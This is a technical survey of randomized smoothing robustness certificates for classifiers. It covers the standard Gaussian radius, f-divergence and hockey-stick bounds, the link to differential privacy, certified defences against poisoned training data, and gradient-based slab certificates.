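# Tighter Randomized Smoothing Certificates from f-Divergences and Gradient Information

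## What the standard smoothing certificate proves and what it leaves unused

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a proof that no change smaller than a stated size can alter its answer on a given input. An adversary can usually take an image that an ordinary neural network classifies correctly and find a perturbation, too small for a person to notice, that makes the network return a wrong label. Researchers have proposed many training methods against such attacks, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them. A proof, or certificate, holds against every attack below that size, including those not yet invented.

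Smoothing needs only the labels that a network returns, whereas most other certification methods analyse the network's internal structure and have trouble with large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the version of the guarantee that became standard. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on ImageNet, a benchmark of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

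### From a noisy vote to a radius

Randomized smoothing starts from a base classifier, which can be any model that returns a class label for an input x. To classify x, the smoothed classifier runs the base classifier on many copies of x, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate (for an image, every pixel value), and returns the most frequent label. The top-class probability, p, is the probability that the base classifier returns this label on a noisy copy of x.

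A small perturbation of x shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions overlap heavily. The vote therefore cannot change much, and if p is well above one half, the winning label keeps its majority. The certified radius is a distance within which this argument rules out any change of label. Distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel from black to white, or 100 pixels by a tenth of the full range each.

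The standard certificate is the radius

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. If the base classifier returns the winning label on 80% of noisy copies, then Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.842 and the certified radius is 0.842σ. At p = 0.5 the radius is zero, and as p approaches 1 it grows without limit.

Raising σ can increase the certified radius, but the added noise also makes images harder for the base classifier to label correctly. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of test images correctly, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (the share of images both correctly labelled and certified to at least that radius) was 49%. With σ = 1.00, certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%, but ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. A sharper proof would increase the radius for the same network and noise level without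 reducing accuracy.

### The worst-case classifier is a half-space

No one can usefully describe the decision regions of a large network, so the proof assumes nothing about them. For a perturbation of length R, it considers all base classifiers that return the winning label with probability p under noise around x, and finds the one for which that probability drops lowest when x is shifted by the perturbation. If this worst-case classifier still returns the winning label with probability above one half, so does the real network.

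Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give a short proof in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* that reduces the problem to one dimension. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so they rotate the axes to align the first with the perturbation, then average over the noise in all the others. This leaves a function g(z), the probability that the base classifier returns the winning label when the noisy input lies a distance z from x along the perturbation. g(z) lies between 0 and 1, and its average over the noise around x is p.

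The next step replaces z with its rank y = Φ(z/σ), the fraction of noise draws around x that fall at or below z. Ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. Writing h(y) for the value of g at rank y, the two probabilities become

at x: ∫₀¹ h(y) dy = p

at the shifted input: ∫₀¹ h(y) w(y) dy, with w(y) = exp( (R/σ)Φ⁻¹(y) − R²/2σ² ).

The weight w(y) is a likelihood ratio, the density at y of the noise around the shifted input divided by the density at y of the noise around x.

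The first line fixes the total area under h at p. The second integral is smallest when all of that area sits where w is smallest, and w rises steadily with y. So the minimum has h = 1 for ranks up to p and h = 0 above. In the original coordinates, the worst-case classifier returns the winning label wherever z ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p) and some other label everywhere beyond. It splits the input space into two half-spaces with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. After the shift, its probability of returning the winning label is

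Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ ),

and this stays above one half exactly when R < σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certificate.

With p = 0.8, the worst-case classifier's flat boundary lies 0.842σ from x. A perturbation of length 0.5σ can lower the winning label's probability to 0.634 at worst, and one of length 0.842σ can lower it to one half. Errors do the most damage when they all lie in the direction of the shift, because the shift gives those points more weight. For a shift of 0.842σ, a point one σ ahead of x has weight 1.63, while a point one σ behind has weight 0.30. The worst-case classifier has all its errors ahead of x, and they make up 20% of the probability before the shift.

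Cohen and colleagues derived the same half-space from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on statistical tests. By the lemma, the most powerful test for deciding which of two known distributions produced an observation, at a given false-alarm rate, compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. In smoothing, the two distributions are the noise around x and the noise around the perturbed input x + δ, and the base classifier acts as the test. Let S be the set of points where the likelihood ratio, the density around x + δ divided by the density around x, is at most a threshold chosen so that noise around x lands in S with probability p. If a base classifier returns the winning label with probability p under noise around x, the lemma guarantees that it returns that label under noise around x + δ at least as often as that noise lands in S.

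For Gaussian noise the likelihood ratio at a point z (now a point in the full input space) is

exp( (δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ² ).

For Gaussian noise, the likelihood ratio depends only on how far z lies along δ, so S is a half-space. The lemma still holds for other noise distributions, but S can have a complicated shape, and its probability may be hard to compute.

### Estimating p from samples

For a neural network, no one can compute p exactly. Cohen and colleagues' procedure draws 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often the base classifier returns that label. From the count it computes a lower confidence bound on p, usually with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is valid at any sample size. If the bound is above one half, the procedure uses it in place of p in the formula; otherwise it abstains. The bound exceeds the true p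 with probability at most 0.1%, so the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

In the example, if exactly 80% of 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower bound is about 0.796, which reduces the radius from 0.842σ to about 0.828σ. With only 2,000 copies, the radius would be about 0.74σ.

The loss is far greater near p = 1. If the base classifier returns the same label everywhere, the true safe distance is infinite. But after n samples that all agree, the 99.9% lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this is about 0.99993, which gives a certified radius of about 3.8σ, the most any image can get from that many samples. A million samples raise this limit only to about 4.35σ. Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) treats even 2,000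 passes through the network per image as too much computation for many uses. Its baseline still uses the same Gaussian bound, which depends only on p and the radius.

The formula also has a two-class form, in which the certified radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the probability of the runner-up label. The standard certificate cautiously assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival, so that q = 1 − p. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the two-class radius is 1.06σ, about a quarter more than the standard 0.842σ. The two-class form can also certify inputs with p below one half. However, its confidence bounds must hold for several classes at once, which makes them looser. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a safe procedure divides the permitted error probability by the number of classes, which is 1,000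 for ImageNet. They reduce the divisor to between 3 and 5 by pooling the rare classes.

### What "tight" means

Two earlier proofs, by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, gave smaller radii for the same setting. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be certified from p alone. For any longer perturbation, there is a base classifier with the same p whose smoothed label changes. This is the half-space classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation.

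The certificate is tight over the set of all classifiers with the same p, so a particular network's label need not change just outside the radius. For example, a base classifier could ignore its input and return label A with probability 0.8 (the theorem also covers random base classifiers). Its top-class probability is 0.8 everywhere, so no perturbation changes the smoothed label, yet the certified radius is still 0.842σ. For a two-class linear classifier, by contrast, smoothing leaves the decisions unchanged, and the certified radius equals the exact distance to the decision boundary.

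The certificate is sound but not complete, meaning that a certified label is safe, but a label it fails to certify may be safe too. Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet smoothed classifier to see how far beyond the certified radius its labels held. The attacks changed the label for 17% of the certified images within 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53% within twice the radius. Attacks can miss, so the remaining images may or may not be safe at those distances. The successful attacks do show that for about half of the certified images, no valid certificate could have reached twice the standard radius, whatever information it used.

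Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, attribute the slack to the shape of the decision boundary, which p does not describe. They compare the certified lower bound on the winning label's probability with the lowest value that probability takes within a given distance. For cone-shaped boundaries, the gap grows as the cone gets sharper, and in the extreme case it approaches 1, its maximum, as the input dimension rises. They also tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, widening the noise slightly made the winning label more likely, which their theorem shows cannot happen where the one-number certificate is exact. Both results are for noise spread uniformly over a ball. A certificate for such noise must allow for the worst case everywhere outside the ball, so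 the size of the gap does not carry over to Gaussian smoothing, but p leaves out the boundary's curvature there too.

### Two ways to generalize the proof

The proof uses a comparison between two noise distributions and a measurement of the base classifier. Work published in 2020 generalized each.

The comparison is exact for Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance because the likelihood ratio is simple. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), which deals with attackers who tamper with training data, reports that Neyman–Pearson tests become unworkable for complicated smoothing schemes and that every new kind of noise or attack needs a new derivation by hand. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham et al., 2020) replaces the exact comparison with bounds on f-divergences, which measure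 how far one distribution is from another. This extends the proof to arbitrary smoothing distributions and to perturbations that are not defined by a simple limit on length. It cannot enlarge the radius in the Gaussian case if p remains the only measurement, because the standard certificate is already tight there.

In the Gaussian case, a larger radius requires measuring more than p. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) defines the certified region as the set of perturbations that don't change the prediction of any smoothed classifier matching the measurements. Each further measurement can only rule out classifiers, so the region either grows or stays the same. The natural next quantity to measure is the gradient of the smoothed classifier, which is how steeply p changes as x moves. The half-space classifier has the steepest gradient for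 its p, while the random labeller above has a gradient of zero. A measured gradient below the maximum therefore rules out the half-space and increases the certified radius.

Levine and colleagues independently derived the same gradient-based radius, but they number certificates differently from Mohapatra and colleagues. Mohapatra and colleagues use the highest order of derivative the certificate takes as input, so a certificate from p alone is "zeroth-order" and one that adds the gradient is "first-order". Levine and colleagues use the kind of bound that results. Knowing p alone gives a bound on slope, which they call first-order, and adding the gradient gives a bound on curvature, which they call second-order. "First-order certificate" therefore means σΦ⁻¹(p) for Levine and colleagues and the improvement on it for Mohapatra and colleagues. Naming certificates by the information they use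 avoids this clash. The standard certificate is then the radius from p alone, and the gradient certificate is the radius from p and the length of the gradient.

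## Certificates from f-divergences

The half-space proof needs the likelihood ratio at every point. An f-divergence summarizes that ratio as a single number, an average over the noise. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, by Dvijotham and colleagues, gives a method that needs only an upper bound on this number, which is often available even when the ratio itself is too complicated to work with.

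### What an f-divergence measures

Let ν be the distribution of noisy copies of x, and ν′ the distribution of noisy copies of the perturbed input. The f-divergence between them is

D_f(ν′‖ν) = E_ν[ f(dν′/dν) ],

where dν′/dν is the likelihood ratio, E_ν is the average over draws from ν, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Otherwise the ratio is above 1 in some places and below 1 in others, and the choice of f sets how much each departure counts. Three choices matter here:

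- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, with f(u) = u log u, is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over draws from ν′.
- **Total variation**, with f(u) = ½|u − 1|, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.
- **Hockey-stick divergence of order β**, with f(u) = max(u − β, 0) − max(1 − β, 0), is the largest amount by which ν′(A) can exceed βν(A) for any event A, if β is at least 1. At β = 1 it equals total variation. The name comes from the graph of f, which is flat up to β and then rises in a straight line.

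The Rényi divergence of order α is log E_ν[(dν′/dν)^α] / (α − 1). It is an increasing function of an f-divergence, though not an f-divergence itself, so a bound on either gives a bound on the other. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence converges to the KL divergence.

For Gaussian noise, all of these depend only on r = ‖δ‖/σ, the length of the perturbation in units of the noise. The KL divergence is r²/2, the Rényi divergence is αr²/2, and total variation is 2Φ(r/2) − 1. For β ≥ 1 the hockey-stick divergence is

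Φ(r/2 − (log β)/r) − βΦ(−r/2 − (log β)/r).

### From a divergence bound to a certificate

A perturbation of x affects the smoothed classifier's output only by changing ν to ν′. To certify a set of perturbations, it is enough to show that the winning label still wins under every ν′ the perturbations can produce. For most kinds of noise, this set of distributions is hard to search.

Dvijotham and colleagues therefore replace the set of distributions an attacker can reach with a larger, simpler one. For each of one or more functions f, they find an upper bound τ_f on the divergence that any allowed perturbation can cause, then consider all distributions within those bounds. This larger set contains every ν′ the attacker can reach, so a certificate that holds for the whole set is sound. It also contains distributions that no perturbation produces, and guarding against those can reduce the certified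 radius.

The search over distributions then shrinks to a search over three numbers. Let p and q be the probabilities of the winning label and the runner-up before the perturbation, and let a, b and c be the probabilities of the winning label, the runner-up and all other labels afterwards. As *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* restates the theorem, the program is

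minimise a − b

subject to a + b + c = 1 and D_f( (a, b, c) ‖ (p, q, 1 − p − q) ) ≤ τ_f for each chosen f.

If the minimum is positive, the label is safe. The program is convex, so standard solvers find its global minimum quickly.

Three numbers suffice because grouping outcomes cannot increase an f-divergence. If ν and ν′ are within τ_f of each other, so are the label probabilities they induce. Conversely, any permitted (a, b, c) comes from some distribution in the enlarged set. Its density is that of ν multiplied by a/p where the base classifier returns the winning label, by b/q where it returns the runner-up, and by c/(1 − p − q) elsewhere.

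This construction also shows why the KL certificate gives a smaller radius than necessary. With two classes, p = 0.8 and a KL bound, the worst distribution multiplies the density by 0.625 throughout the winning label's region and by 2.5 everywhere else. Shifting a Gaussian cannot produce this distribution, because the likelihood ratio between the shifted and original Gaussians changes continuously along the direction of the shift. The KL certificate therefore covers distributions that cannot arise from any shift of the input.

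### Two hockey-stick orders are enough

The loss disappears with the right hockey-stick divergences. Write H(β) for the largest value of ν′(A) − βν(A) over all events A. For β ≥ 1 this is the hockey-stick divergence itself. By definition, every event satisfies

ν′(A) ≤ βν(A) + H(β).

Here A is the event that the base classifier returns a label other than the winning one. Its probability is 1 − p before the perturbation, and so at most β(1 − p) + H(β) afterwards. This bound holds for every β, so the best choice is the β that minimizes it. For p = 0.8 and a Gaussian shift of 0.842σ, β = 1.425 gives 1.425 × 0.2 + 0.215 = 0.5. The half-space classifier can reach this probability, so the bound is exact.

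The likelihood ratio equals 1.425 on the half-space's boundary. The set of points where the ratio exceeds β attains H(β), and when β = 1.425, this set is the region where the worst-case classifier errs. The Neyman–Pearson lemma uses a threshold chosen in the same way.

With more than two classes, one order bounds how far the winning label's probability can fall, and a second bounds how far the runner-up's can rise. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that two well-chosen orders always recover the best certificate obtainable from p and q. In the earlier example with p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the orders are about 1.39 and 2.22, and together they give the two-class radius of 1.06σ. The theorem holds for any smoothing distribution, but choosing the two orders requires knowing H(β) over a range of β, which is hard for some kinds of noise.

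### How much radius each divergence gives

With two classes, an attack must lower the winning label's probability to one half to succeed. For each divergence, the certified radius is therefore the r at which the divergence between two Gaussians whose means are r apart equals the divergence between (½, ½) and (p, 1 − p). For KL, this gives r² = −log(4p(1 − p)) with r in units of σ, so the radius at p = 0.8 is 0.668σ.

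| Bound | Radius at p = 0.8 | Radius at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues (differential privacy) | 0.235σ | 0.555σ |
| KL | 0.668σ | 1.797σ |
| Rényi, best order (Li and colleagues) | 0.674σ | 1.908σ |
| Total variation | 0.771σ | 1.318σ |
| Hockey-stick, best order | 0.842σ | 2.326σ |

The last row equals the standard certificate, so for Gaussian noise with Euclidean perturbations, the framework improves only on the older bounds of Lecuyer and of Li.

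The ranking of the other rows changes as p grows. Total variation is close to the tight radius when p is near one half, but it certifies at most 1.349σ, even at p = 1, and at p = 0.99 it gives a smaller radius than KL. A hockey-stick divergence of fixed order β also does well only near one value of p. At p = 0.8, β = 2 gives about 0.757σ, slightly less than total variation, while at p = 0.99 the best order is about 15.

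*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) compared several divergences in this way and ranked KL below both chi-squared and Hellinger. That ranking depends on an error. Hayes takes the KL divergence between the two Gaussians to be r², which is the value for noise with half the variance, and gets a radius of 0.472σ at p = 0.8. With the correct value of r²/2, KL and chi-squared give the same two-class radius at every p, and at p = 0.8 both exceed Hellinger's 0.649σ. Hayes's finding that the best Rényi order beats chi-squared still holds.

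### When knowing more about the base classifier helps

The program over three probabilities is "information-limited", in Dvijotham and colleagues' term, because it must hold for every base classifier with the same p and q. They also give a "full-information" program for one particular base classifier. Let ψ be the score the base classifier gives the winning label on a noisy copy minus the score it gives a rival. For a single divergence, the program is to maximise

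κ − tτ_f − E_ν[ (tf)*(κ − ψ) ]

over all κ and all t ≥ 0, where (tf)* is the convex conjugate of tf, defined by (tf)*(s) = max over u ≥ 0 of su − tf(u). If the maximum is positive, the winning label's average score stays above the rival's.

The base classifier enters this formula only through the distribution of ψ. If it returns hard labels, ψ can only be 1 (the winning label), −1 (the rival) or 0 (anything else), and the average becomes

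p(tf)*(κ − 1) + q(tf)*(κ + 1) + (1 − p − q)(tf)*(κ).

An f-divergence depends on how often each likelihood ratio occurs, not on where in the input space it occurs, so the shape of the decision regions has no effect and only p and q matter. For the majority vote of a hard-label classifier, the full-information program therefore adds nothing, however much is known about the network.

When the base classifier outputs numerical scores instead of labels, the distribution of scores can certify a larger radius than their average alone. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a base classifier whose score for the winning class is concentrated at 0.55. No perturbation can change its average, so the true certified radius is infinite. A certificate from the average alone must also hold for a classifier that scores 1 on 55% of the noise and 0 on the rest, so its radius is only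 0.126σ. Likewise, if the random labeller of the previous section reported the probability 0.8 on each noisy copy instead of drawing a label, the full-information program could certify any perturbation.

Using the scores means averaging them instead of counting votes, and it takes more computation. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the full-information algorithm computes many moments of the base classifier and is 100 times slower than methods that use p alone.

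### Noise other than Gaussian

In 2020, Dvijotham and colleagues aimed mainly for generality. They reported improvements over existing methods, in either certified robustness or computing time, on several image classification tasks and one audio task. But their framework shifts the difficulty to finding τ_f for each combination of noise and attack.

Yang and colleagues' chief criticism was that the convex program is easy but the bounds have to be worked out by hand. For noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖_p), Dvijotham and colleagues could bound the divergences only when the attacker's budget used the same norm. Yang and colleagues' approach, which tracks how fast an event's probability can grow as the noise shifts, also covers mismatched pairs, such as Laplace noise against an attacker who may change every pixel by a small fixed amount. They also pointed out that Dvijotham and colleagues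 used hockey-stick divergences only for Gaussian noise and otherwise relied on KL and Rényi divergences, which are easier to compute but give looser certificates.

The choice of divergence can substantially change the certified radius, for example when the noise is Laplace, with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/λ), and the attacker's budget limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At p = 0.8, the tight radius is −λ log(2(1 − p)) = 0.916λ, while a KL bound gives 0.751λ. A Rényi bound reaches the tight radius as its order goes to infinity. For Gaussian noise at the same p, the best order is about 1.5, and the resulting radius is still well below the tight one.

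Later work has derived many of the missing formulas. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea give closed-form hockey-stick divergences for Gaussian noise, uniform noise, and noise that randomly flips discrete values, and they compute the Laplace case by numerical integration. They also prove that if one pair of distributions has the larger hockey-stick divergence at every order, it has the larger f-divergence for every f. All the bounds can then be computed from a single worst-case perturbation, and Rose and Oprea show that one exists for Gaussian and uniform noise under every ℓp limit on the perturbation.

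### The link to differential privacy

The first proof for randomized smoothing came from differential privacy, a theory of how much the output of a randomized computation can reveal about any one record in its data. A computation is differentially private if changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its old value plus a small allowance. With β = e^ε, this is the inequality ν′(A) ≤ βν(A) + H(β). The smallest valid allowance, as a function of ε, is called the privacy profile, and it equals the worst-case value of H(β).

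Lecuyer and colleagues used the same inequality in 2018, but in place of the exact allowance for Gaussian noise they used a textbook upper bound that holds only for ε up to 1. That bound accounts for much of the gap between 0.235σ and 0.842σ in the table. The exact allowance at the best ε would have given the standard certificate.

Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, make the correspondence explicit. They credit Dvijotham and colleagues and Yang and colleagues with using it implicitly, without connecting it to privacy. In their account, the hypothesis-testing proof and the hockey-stick proof describe the same limit, and each converts exactly into the other. The two differ in practice when a system adds randomness at several stages. Optimal tests for the combined system are usually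 too hard to find, but privacy researchers have built software that combines the stages' profiles numerically.

A simple case of theirs has a closed formula. Split the training data into N parts, train one model on each, and let the base classifier pick one of the N models at random and apply it to a noisy copy of the test image. An attacker who changes R training examples can spoil at most R models. If the test-time noise alone has allowance H(β), the whole system has allowance

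R/N + (1 − R/N)H(β).

The certificate covers both attacks together. With p = 0.8, N = 100 and R = 10, it gives the test image a certified radius of 0.625σ, compared with 0.842σ when the training data are clean.

Saxena and colleagues' larger application is DP-SGD, a training method that computes each update on a random batch of examples, limits each example's influence and adds Gaussian noise. For an attacker who adds or removes up to R training examples, they compute a separate profile for each mix of additions and removals and take the worst result. The certificate is tight against such an attacker if only the label probabilities are known. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, it improved on earlier certificates based on Rényi divergences. Estimating the label probabilities requires training many models.

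### Certificates against poisoned training data

Dvijotham and colleagues' argument also works when the noise is added to something other than an image. *CRFL* (2021) applies it to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model. It adds noise to the model's parameters and bounds the KL divergence. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses a similar duality proof for noise added to weights and inputs together.

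Rose and Oprea add noise to whole training sets. Their attacker may alter m of the n training examples, each by at most a distance η, and in a backdoor attack may also alter the test image. The defence trains thousands of models, each on k examples drawn at random with replacement and perturbed with Gaussian noise, and returns the label most of the models choose. The smoothing distribution is then a mixture of n^k Gaussians, one for each possible draw. Sorting the space of training sets by likelihood ratio is infeasible because the numerator and denominator each have n^k terms.

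A divergence bound needs much less. The clean and the poisoned mixtures give the same weight to the same draw, so their components can be matched in pairs. The divergence between the mixtures is at most the weighted average of the divergences between the pairs, because f-divergences are jointly convex. Each pair depends only on j, the number of poisoned examples drawn, and those examples move the training set by a total distance of at most η√j. This gives

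τ_f = Σ_j P(j) D_f(η√j/σ),

where P(j) is the binomial probability of drawing j poisoned examples and D_f(r) is the Gaussian divergence at distance r. The sum has only k + 1 terms. For a backdoor attack, η²j under the square root becomes η²j plus the square of the permitted change to the test image.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, each model sees k = 100 examples, and η = σ. About 37% of the draws then contain no poisoned example, and another 37% contain exactly one. The bound on total variation is 0.288, so with two classes any label with p above 0.788 is safe. Both simpler defences fail here. With subsampling but no noise, every draw that contains a poisoned example must be counted as lost. These are 63% of the draws, so no value of p is high enough. With RAB, an earlier defence that adds Gaussian noise to the full training set without subsampling, the total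 perturbation is 10σ, and the standard certificate covers that radius only if p is within about 10⁻²³ of 1.

The experiments show the same pattern. On MNIST-17, a two-class subset of MNIST, Rose and Oprea tested backdoor attacks that could change each poisoned image and the test image by a distance of 1. With 2% of the training set poisoned, their method kept a certified accuracy of over 45%, while RAB certified nothing. The benefit of limiting η shrinks quickly as η grows. On the full MNIST set with only the training images poisoned, the certificate at η = 2 was nearly the same as for an attacker who could replace the images outright. For problems with more than two classes, adding noise to the training labels did not improve on plain subsampling.

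Rose and Oprea's certificates exactly match those of two earlier poisoning defences, one based on subsampling and one that adds random flips, and also cover attacks and types of noise that those defences could not handle. Like the standard certificate, they use no measurements of the models except the label probabilities. Rose and Oprea suggest that properties of the learner, such as how smoothly its output varies with the data, could tighten the certificates further.

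## Certificates that use the gradient of the smoothed classifier

The gradient certificate uses a measurement of the gradient ∇p(x) as well as p. The gradient is a vector that points in the direction in which p rises fastest, and its length, or norm, is the rate of that rise. Levine and colleagues took the idea from work on shallow networks, where a bound on curvature had given larger certificates than a bound on slope alone. They found that all smoothed classifiers obey a similar curvature bound.

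### A gradient from labels alone

A base classifier that returns only labels has no useful gradient of its own, because its output stays constant as the input moves and then jumps at a decision boundary. Gaussian noise blurs the jumps. Let f(y) be 1 if the base classifier returns the winning label at y, and 0 otherwise. Then

p(x) = ∫ f(y) φ_σ(y − x) dy,

where φ_σ is the density of the noise. The input x appears only in this density, which is smooth, so p has a gradient even though f does not. The derivative of the density with respect to x is the density itself times (y − x)/σ², and y − x is the noise ε. This gives

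∇p(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ².

The formula averages the noise vectors that leave the winning label in place. The noise as a whole averages to zero, so the errors give the same gradient with the sign reversed:

∇p(x) = −(1 − p) E[ε | error] / σ².

The gradient therefore measures how lopsided the errors are. For the half-space classifier with p = 0.8, the errors make up 20% of the noise and lie on average 1.40σ ahead of x, so the gradient norm is 0.2 × 1.40/σ = 0.280/σ. The half-space has the largest gradient norm of any classifier with the same p because its errors lie as far to one side as possible. For any p, this maximum is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density.

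### The worst case becomes a slab

The worst-case problem is the same as before, with one more constraint. Measure position along the perturbation in units of σ, as u, and let r = R/σ be the length of the perturbation in the same units. With g(u) as in the half-space proof, the problem is to

minimise ∫ g(u) φ(u) exp(ru − r²/2) du

subject to ∫ g(u) φ(u) du = p and ∫ u g(u) φ(u) du = −σ‖∇p(x)‖.

The second constraint fixes the slope of p along the perturbation. Levine and colleagues prove that the minimum falls as this slope becomes more negative, so the worst perturbation points directly against the gradient. The constraint uses the slope in that direction, which is why the Euclidean radius depends on the norm of the gradient and not on its direction.

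Lagrange multipliers λ and μ combine the objective and the constraints into one integral, apart from constants:

∫ g(u) φ(u) [ exp(ru − r²/2) − λ − μu ] du.

The minimising g is 1 where the bracket is negative, which is where the exponential curve lies below the line λ + μu, and 0 elsewhere. The curve is convex, so it lies below the line on a single interval. The worst-case classifier therefore returns the winning label inside a slab between two parallel planes perpendicular to the perturbation, and errs outside it. The half-space is the limiting case in which the plane behind x goes to infinity.

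If the slab runs from sσ to tσ, with s < t, the radius R follows from three equations:

Φ(t) − Φ(s) = p

φ(t) − φ(s) = σ‖∇p(x)‖

Φ(t − R/σ) − Φ(s − R/σ) = ½.

The first two equations determine the slab, and the third gives the radius. Mohapatra and colleagues print the second equation with the sign of its left side reversed, which would give the half-space classifier a negative radius. Levine and colleagues print the correct sign.

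If p = 0.8 and the gradient is half as large as it could be, the slab runs from −1.68σ to 1.02σ. The error region ahead of x then contains 15.4% of the noise, and the one behind contains 4.6%. A perturbation of 1.01σ raises the share ahead to almost 50% and cuts the share behind to 0.4%, so the winning label's probability falls to one half.

| p | Largest possible gradient norm | Radius at the largest gradient | Radius at half of it | Radius at zero gradient |
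|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.386/σ | 0.25σ | 0.39σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.8 | 0.280/σ | 0.84σ | 1.01σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.99 | 0.027/σ | 2.33σ | 2.43σ | 2.58σ |

The radius at the largest gradient equals the standard certificate. A zero gradient increases it by 169% at p = 0.6 but only 11% at p = 0.99. The relative gain is greatest for inputs whose top class barely wins the vote. At p = 0.51, a zero gradient raises the radius from 0.025σ to about 0.22σ. The absolute gain peaks at about 0.46σ, near p = 0.69.

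The standard certificate relies on the fact that Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. A function constrained only by this bound could have zero gradient at x, where p = 0.8, and then fall at the maximum rate to reach one half at a distance of 0.842σ. The theorem shows that a smoothed classifier with the same value and gradient at x cannot reach one half before 1.27σ. Levine and colleagues conclude that Gaussian smoothing cannot produce every function that satisfies the bound.

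With several classes, the same theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of each other class, and comparing these with the lower bound for the top class could certify more. The comparison must cover every other class, because a less likely class with a steeper gradient may overtake the top class before the runner-up does. Levine and colleagues do not claim that such a certificate would be tight, since a single base classifier may not be able to produce the worst case for every class at once.

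### Why a zero gradient helps so little

The gradient is an average, so two equal error regions on opposite sides of x are enough to make it zero. The errors don't have to surround x at an equal distance on all sides, and the attacker can still move towards half of them with a single perturbation. With p = 0.8, each region contains 10% of the noise, so the certified radius is close to the standard certificate for p = 0.9, which is 1.28σ. It is slightly smaller because the region behind x still contains 0.5% of the noise after the shift. With p = 0.6, that region still contains 6%, and the radius is 0.68σ instead of the 0.84σ given by the standard certificate for p = 0.8.

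Another base classifier returns the winning label inside a ball around x and a wrong label everywhere outside it. The gradient is zero by symmetry, so with p again at 0.8, the certificate is again 1.27σ. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, however, the smoothed classifier keeps its label out to about 8σ. The slab and the ball have the same p and the same gradient, so any certificate based only on those two quantities gives both the same radius.

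Levine and colleagues therefore present their theorem as a negative result. Because the bound is tight, no proof from the same two measurements can improve it, and they suggest that this should guide, or limit, further work on higher-order certificates. Their conclusion is sound for the Euclidean radius and those two measurements, but it doesn't extend to second derivatives. Along the direction of attack, the slab's second derivative at x is −0.45/σ², while the ball's is about −0.007/σ², so measuring the curvature would rule out the slab.

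### The certified region

Mohapatra and colleagues wanted to find the whole certified region, not only the Euclidean radius. The region certified from p alone is a ball, because p contains no information about direction. Using the gradient, which does contain this information, can stretch the region.

To find how far the region extends in a given direction v, they solve the worst-case problem with the full gradient vector as a constraint. The worst-case classifier now depends on two coordinates, one along v and one along the part of the gradient at right angles to v, and its boundary is generally curved. After a shift of length rσ along v, the winning label's probability is at least

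∫ φ(u − r) Φ(c(u)) du, with c(u) = c₀ + c₁u + c₂e^(ru).

Three equations set the constants so that the classifier matches p, the slope along v and the slope at right angles to v.

The region is symmetric around the gradient's axis. It extends farthest in the direction of the gradient and least in the opposite direction. At p = 0.8 and half the maximum gradient, these distances are 1.67σ and 1.01σ. If the gradient is zero instead, the region is a ball of radius 1.27σ.

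At the maximum gradient, only the half-space classifier fits the measurements, so the certified region is the entire half-space on x's side of the boundary. The boundary is still only 0.842σ from x. A large gradient therefore greatly expands the region without changing the Euclidean radius. A small gradient increases the radius, but the region stays compact.

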